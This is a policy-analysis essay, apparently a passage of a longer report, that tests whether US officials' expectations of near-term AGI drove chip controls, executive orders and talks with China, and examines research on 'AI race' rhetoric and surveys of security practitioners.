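Under the *racing* hypothesis, AGI would give its owner a decisive advantage, so if it is near, coming second is intolerable and officials will sacrifice a great deal to come first. *Against racing to AGI* notes that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both say a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI before authoritarian states do. If the hypothesis is right, the officials who expected AGI soonest should have pushed hardest to deny China chips and speed up American companies, even if that meant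 losing trade.

The *caution* hypothesis is that officials who think AGI is near and dangerous will see tests, limits and talks with rivals as urgent. If this is right, they would have asked for mandatory testing, funding for research on how to control AI, and agreements with Beijing, and would have accepted some delay in return.

According to the *rivalry* hypothesis, an older contest with China and the interests of American companies drove policy, and officials took some of the terms they used to defend it from talk of AGI. If so, decisions would have changed with trade talks, lobbying and elections, and officials would have used the same terms to defend opposite policies.

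A little algebra shows why a near date cannot decide between racing and caution by itself. Suppose racing raises the chance that America gets AGI first by $\Delta q$ and the chance of a catastrophe by $\Delta r$. If $W$ is the harm of losing to China and $C$ the harm of the catastrophe, racing is worthwhile when

$$\Delta q \, W > \Delta r \, C.$$

If racing adds 20 percentage points to the chance of winning and 5 to the chance of catastrophe, an official should race only if she thinks catastrophe would be less than four times as bad as losing. This comparison does not include the date when AGI arrives. A nearer date makes her choice more urgent, and it may also increase the added risk of catastrophe because researchers have less time to learn how to control AGI. But her choice still depends heavily on how she compares the two harms.

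Some officials might consider the harm from a disaster ($C$) and the benefit of winning the race ($W$) about equal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning from *Superintelligence Strategy* that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they thought falling behind was unacceptable, just as some people in the Cold War thought it better to be "dead than Red". In that case, racing is worthwhile whenever it raises the chance of winning more than the chance of disaster.

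People who take AGI seriously have reached very different conclusions. The race and slowdown endings of "AI 2027" start from the same forecast. CNAS (December 2025) noted that proposals ranged from an AGI Manhattan Project to using military force to stop anyone from building AGI.

### Six decisions

| Decision | What the people involved said they believed | Likely without a belief that AGI was near? | Best fit |
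|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, October 2022 | Buchanan: computing power would decide who led in AI. Sullivan: China should not get a key input | Yes, though perhaps narrower | Rivalry, with some racing |
| National security memorandum, October 2024 | AI might become more powerful and more general; no date | The push to adopt AI, yes; some of the tests, probably not | Racing and caution |
| Manhattan Project recommendation, November 2024 | Helberg: China was racing to AGI. Kuiken: expect to be surprised. No date | No | Racing |
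| H200 sales, December 2025 | Sacks and Krishnan: AGI was not near. Trump gave no view | Yes, and more likely | Commerce and trade talks |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Vance: new models could disrupt banks and hospitals. No AGI forecast | Yes | Caution about existing models |
| US-China dialogue, September 2026 | Trump: whoever won "SI" would win. No date | Probably | Caution, or ordinary diplomacy |

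The third column is a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. Nobody can check it directly, but there is helpful evidence for some of the decisions.

Either a race for AGI or ordinary rivalry with China could have led to chip controls, so the more useful question is why the 2022 controls were so broad. In *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*, Alan Estevez recalled that the White House wanted to restrict more items, while his own Commerce Department wanted a more tailored rule. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, later said that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand". Rivalry alone does not explain this disagreement, because these officials served the same president and faced the same rival. Ben Buchanan, one of the firmest believers in the importance of computing power to AI, was among those who wanted broader controls. But the Commerce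 Department is supposed to promote trade, so its officials might have resisted broad controls whatever they thought of AI.

Some version of the controls would probably have gone ahead anyway. Both parties in Congress welcomed them, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), and Republicans wanted more.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives AGI a larger role, saying that concern about its arrival partly drove the Biden administration's chip policy. But it also says that key officials became increasingly concerned about AGI after ChatGPT's release, when the first controls were already in force. The belief therefore explains the later rules better than the first ones. The diffusion rule of January 2025 is not in the table, but it would be the strongest case there of racing that a government put into force. Gregory Allen, an outside analyst who supported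 the rule, said of AGI in TIME that "it matters a lot that the United States gets there before China".

**The 2024 memorandum.** The memorandum called for voluntary tests of whether models could automate the development of other dangerous models. An official who thought general AI was decades away would have had little reason to run such tests, so this is the best evidence among the six that expecting more general AI led to caution. The same administration was also thinking about beating China. Axios reported in January 2025, in a passage that Transformer quotes, that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials "came back to China".

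The Manhattan Project recommendation is the clearest example of racing among the table's six entries. It is also the only one that was merely advice, and Congress did not follow it.

According to Transformer, *The New Yorker* reported that in 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". The story partly supports the rivalry hypothesis, because a company was using China to ask for money long before most officials expected AGI. But it also suggests that talk of a race was not enough on its own. Altman did not get the money in 2017, and a congressional commission made a similar proposal only after the models had improved greatly and relations with China had worsened.

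Jake Sullivan told *The New York Times* that the decision to allow H200 chip sales to China "is nuts". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* quotes this remark and argues that the critics' objections depend on superintelligence being imminent. It says superintelligence isn't imminent because progress has levelled off, but the models of 2026 have made that claim about progress out of date. The article also overstates how much the objections depend on imminent superintelligence, since Sullivan could object to giving China's military better chips even if superintelligence never arrived.

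The comparison between the two administrations is the best evidence that beliefs about AGI affect policy. Biden's team included people who thought very powerful AI was coming, and it tried to keep chips from China. Trump's advisers said AGI was not near, and Trump allowed chip sales to China. The racing hypothesis predicts this difference, but the administrations also differed in their trade policy, industry allies and president, and two cases are too few to separate these causes. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) links the earlier relaxation of chip controls to business interests.

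The trade-press article *AI Security Order Acknowledges Risks, But Stops Short of Regulating Industry* suggests that Executive Order 14409 may have been a response to Claude Mythos Preview, which was a demonstration of hacking ability, not a forecast of AGI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The text in the Federal Register calls for stronger defenses and "global AI dominance" in the same paragraph. Grant's *How the Quiet Signing of New White House Exec Order Impacts AI* recounts Politico's judgment that Trump had "found an order he could live with".

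The idea of talks with China about AI predated the Hugging Face attack of July 2026. In May, Transformer cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the US and Chinese governments were considering official discussions on AI led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Mythos or preparations for Trump's meetings with Xi Jinping could have prompted the idea. But that spring Bessent also wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Governments often open emergency channels with rivals they are trying to beat, so the dialogue does not show that Washington had chosen caution over competition.

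Across the six, the belief seems to have affected the scope and details of policy more than its direction. That conclusion could underrate the caution hypothesis, because the table includes only what officials did or recommended. The hypothesis also predicts compulsory limits on dangerous models, but Washington never adopted a lasting system of them. Either few senior officials both expected AGI soon and feared it, or those who did lost the argument.

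### Does calling AGI a security threat create the race?

Some critics of Leopold Aschenbrenner think that both the way he described AGI and the policies he wanted are dangerous. They draw on the work of Nathan Sears, a political scientist whose 2023 dissertation at the University of Toronto asked why governments so often fail to deal with threats to humanity. Sears examined ten such threats, including nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the hole in the ozone layer.

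Sears argued that leaders can describe a threat in two competing ways. If they say that it endangers humanity, restraint and cooperation make sense, but if they say that it endangers the nation, the obvious response is to get ahead of the enemy. He found that cooperation usually failed when the great powers chose the national description. After the Second World War, for example, Washington and Moscow discussed putting atomic energy under international control, but each came to fear falling behind the other more than it feared an arms race.

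Applied to "Situational Awareness", the argument runs as follows:

1. A writer with inside knowledge tells officials that America's survival depends on reaching superintelligence before China.
2. Officials accept this and move AI policy into secret channels, where scientists worried about safety have less influence.
3. A pause or a joint international project comes to look like surrender.
4. China's leaders see America racing for a decisive weapon and start a programme of their own.
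5. American officials take the Chinese programme as proof that the writer was right.

On this view, Aschenbrenner's prediction of a government AGI project was partly an attempt to bring one about. One critic counted 31 mentions of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity".

Aschenbrenner argued that if America had a comfortable lead, it could give up some of it to make superintelligence safe. His critics doubt that a government convinced its survival was at stake would ever slow down, and there is some precedent for their doubt. The United States carried on with the Manhattan Project after Germany's bomb effort had failed, and in the late 1950s many Americans feared a "missile gap" that did not exist. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner seemed to assume China would not go to war to stop America from getting superintelligence. They also doubt that Washington would care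 enough about safety to give up part of its lead.

Sears's cases are weaker evidence that talk of national survival itself makes governments less likely to cooperate. A government that gave up ozone-depleting chemicals lost no military power, whereas one that gave up nuclear weapons might lose a great deal. Countries with more at stake are more likely both to talk about national survival and to refuse to cooperate, so the language may be a result of the rivalry.

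Most of the sequence has also not happened. Washington has not started an AGI project, and in 2025 it allowed sales of advanced chips to China, its supposed rival for survival. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite the H200 sales as a sign that the government has not consistently tried to race. Aschenbrenner persuaded many readers that AI mattered to national security, but far fewer officials accepted the extraordinary measures he thought this required.

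### Research on the language of the race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, warned in 2018 that both the story of an AI race and an actual race could be dangerous. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) used their work to argue that either the story or the race makes precautions and cooperation less likely.

In his later essay "The Most Dangerous Fiction", he argues more specifically that the story that China is racing America to superintelligence, and means to turn it into lasting dominance, is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He thinks some of those people believe it and others may be exaggerating. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument that the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

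Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues traced how the technology industry used the story in a 2026 paper, which one of them summarised for Transformer. They found companies citing China for very different purposes:

- Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restrictions on technology such as facial recognition would make America fall behind.
- In 2024 a website paid for by Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".
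- OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI plan.

Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, told Transformer that in Washington you could "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

Others have also found the arms race being used as an argument against regulation. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* dates industry's use of this argument to the mid-2010s. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials use it too, and quotes Senator Ted Cruz's remark that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation". According to *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the prospect of AGI strengthens the argument, because AGI developers can present themselves as strategic assets even when nobody knows whether AGI is feasible.

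This research is convincing about who uses the language and who benefits, but it offers weaker evidence that the language changed a decision, partly because the companies wanted opposite policies. Anthropic cited competition with China to ask for tighter chip controls, and Nvidia cited it to ask for looser ones. If both Biden's controls and Trump's sales count as victories for commercial interests, the rivalry hypothesis can explain almost any outcome. It is useful only if it can be used to predict which companies will win. Transformer discloses that its main funder also paid for work at two of the institutions it says shaped Biden's approach, which at least suggests that the article was not written to flatter its backers.

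An obvious reply is that America and China would compete over AI even if nobody called it a race, because they would still have disputes over Taiwan, cyber spying and military power. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the real stakes of the chip controls are advanced AI systems and the computing power they need.

That is a good answer to the claim that the rivalry is invented. But Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is narrower, and Beijing's plans fit it. The AI+ Initiative, China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan that Beijing released in March 2026 refers only to exploring "development paths for general artificial intelligence".

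America and China could still end up racing to AGI. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American controls and Chinese retaliation reinforcing each other, and Kyle Chan told Congress that the controls had helped drive China's programme to make its own chips. China was responding to American actions, so gentler language might not have made much difference. The evidence that language matters is weaker. Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI plan in July 2025. One Chinese participant said there that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

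### What officials would choose

The 2026 survey of security practitioners offers the clearest evidence that people can expect AGI soon without wanting to race. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found that 80 percent of respondents expected AGI by 2035, but only 29 percent leaned towards speed over safety. Even if all of that 29 percent expected AGI by 2035, at least 51 percent of respondents expected it by then without leaning towards speed.

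The same arithmetic weakens the case that the belief produced caution. Since 32 percent leaned towards safety, at least 48 percent expected AGI by 2035 without leaning that way. The two camps differed by only three or four people, and the largest group wanted a balance. The respondents' main fear was hostile use of AI, for instance to make cyber or biological weapons, which the Institute for Security and Technology reports 72 percent put among their top three threats. An official with that fear could favour testing American models or trying to stay ahead of China's.

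Respondents also gave some support to the commercial explanation. They worried that the government's reliance on industry expertise could let companies capture their regulators, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

An experiment could show whether expecting AGI soon changes officials' policy choices, which a survey taken at one time cannot. Researchers might give one group of officials credible evidence that AGI will arrive by 2029, give another group evidence for 2050, and ask both to choose among chip controls, compulsory tests and talks with Beijing. By also varying how dangerous the AGI sounded, they could see whether the date or the danger affected those choices more.

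No experiment or interview study published in 2025 or 2026 is known to have settled the question. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that few studies of politicians' opinions on AI exist. The earlier American study it cites surveyed 690 local officials on topics such as self-driving cars and robotic surgery. The closest experiment, in *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), involved 117 British members of Parliament in October 2024 and concerned automated nuclear weapons systems, not AGI.

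Researchers who cannot recruit officials might start by studying the public. *Out of the Loop Again* cites a review of 162 pairs of experiments in which elites and ordinary people responded in the same direction more than 98 percent of the time. But other studies have found larger differences on nuclear weapons, and officials may also differ from the public on AGI.

Interviews with former officials tell us more about real decisions, but they depend on memory. Drafts, meeting notes and emails from the time would be better evidence. They could show, for example, whether anyone in the White House cited a forecast of AGI when choosing which chips to restrict in 2022, or whether anyone raised one before Trump approved the H200 sales.
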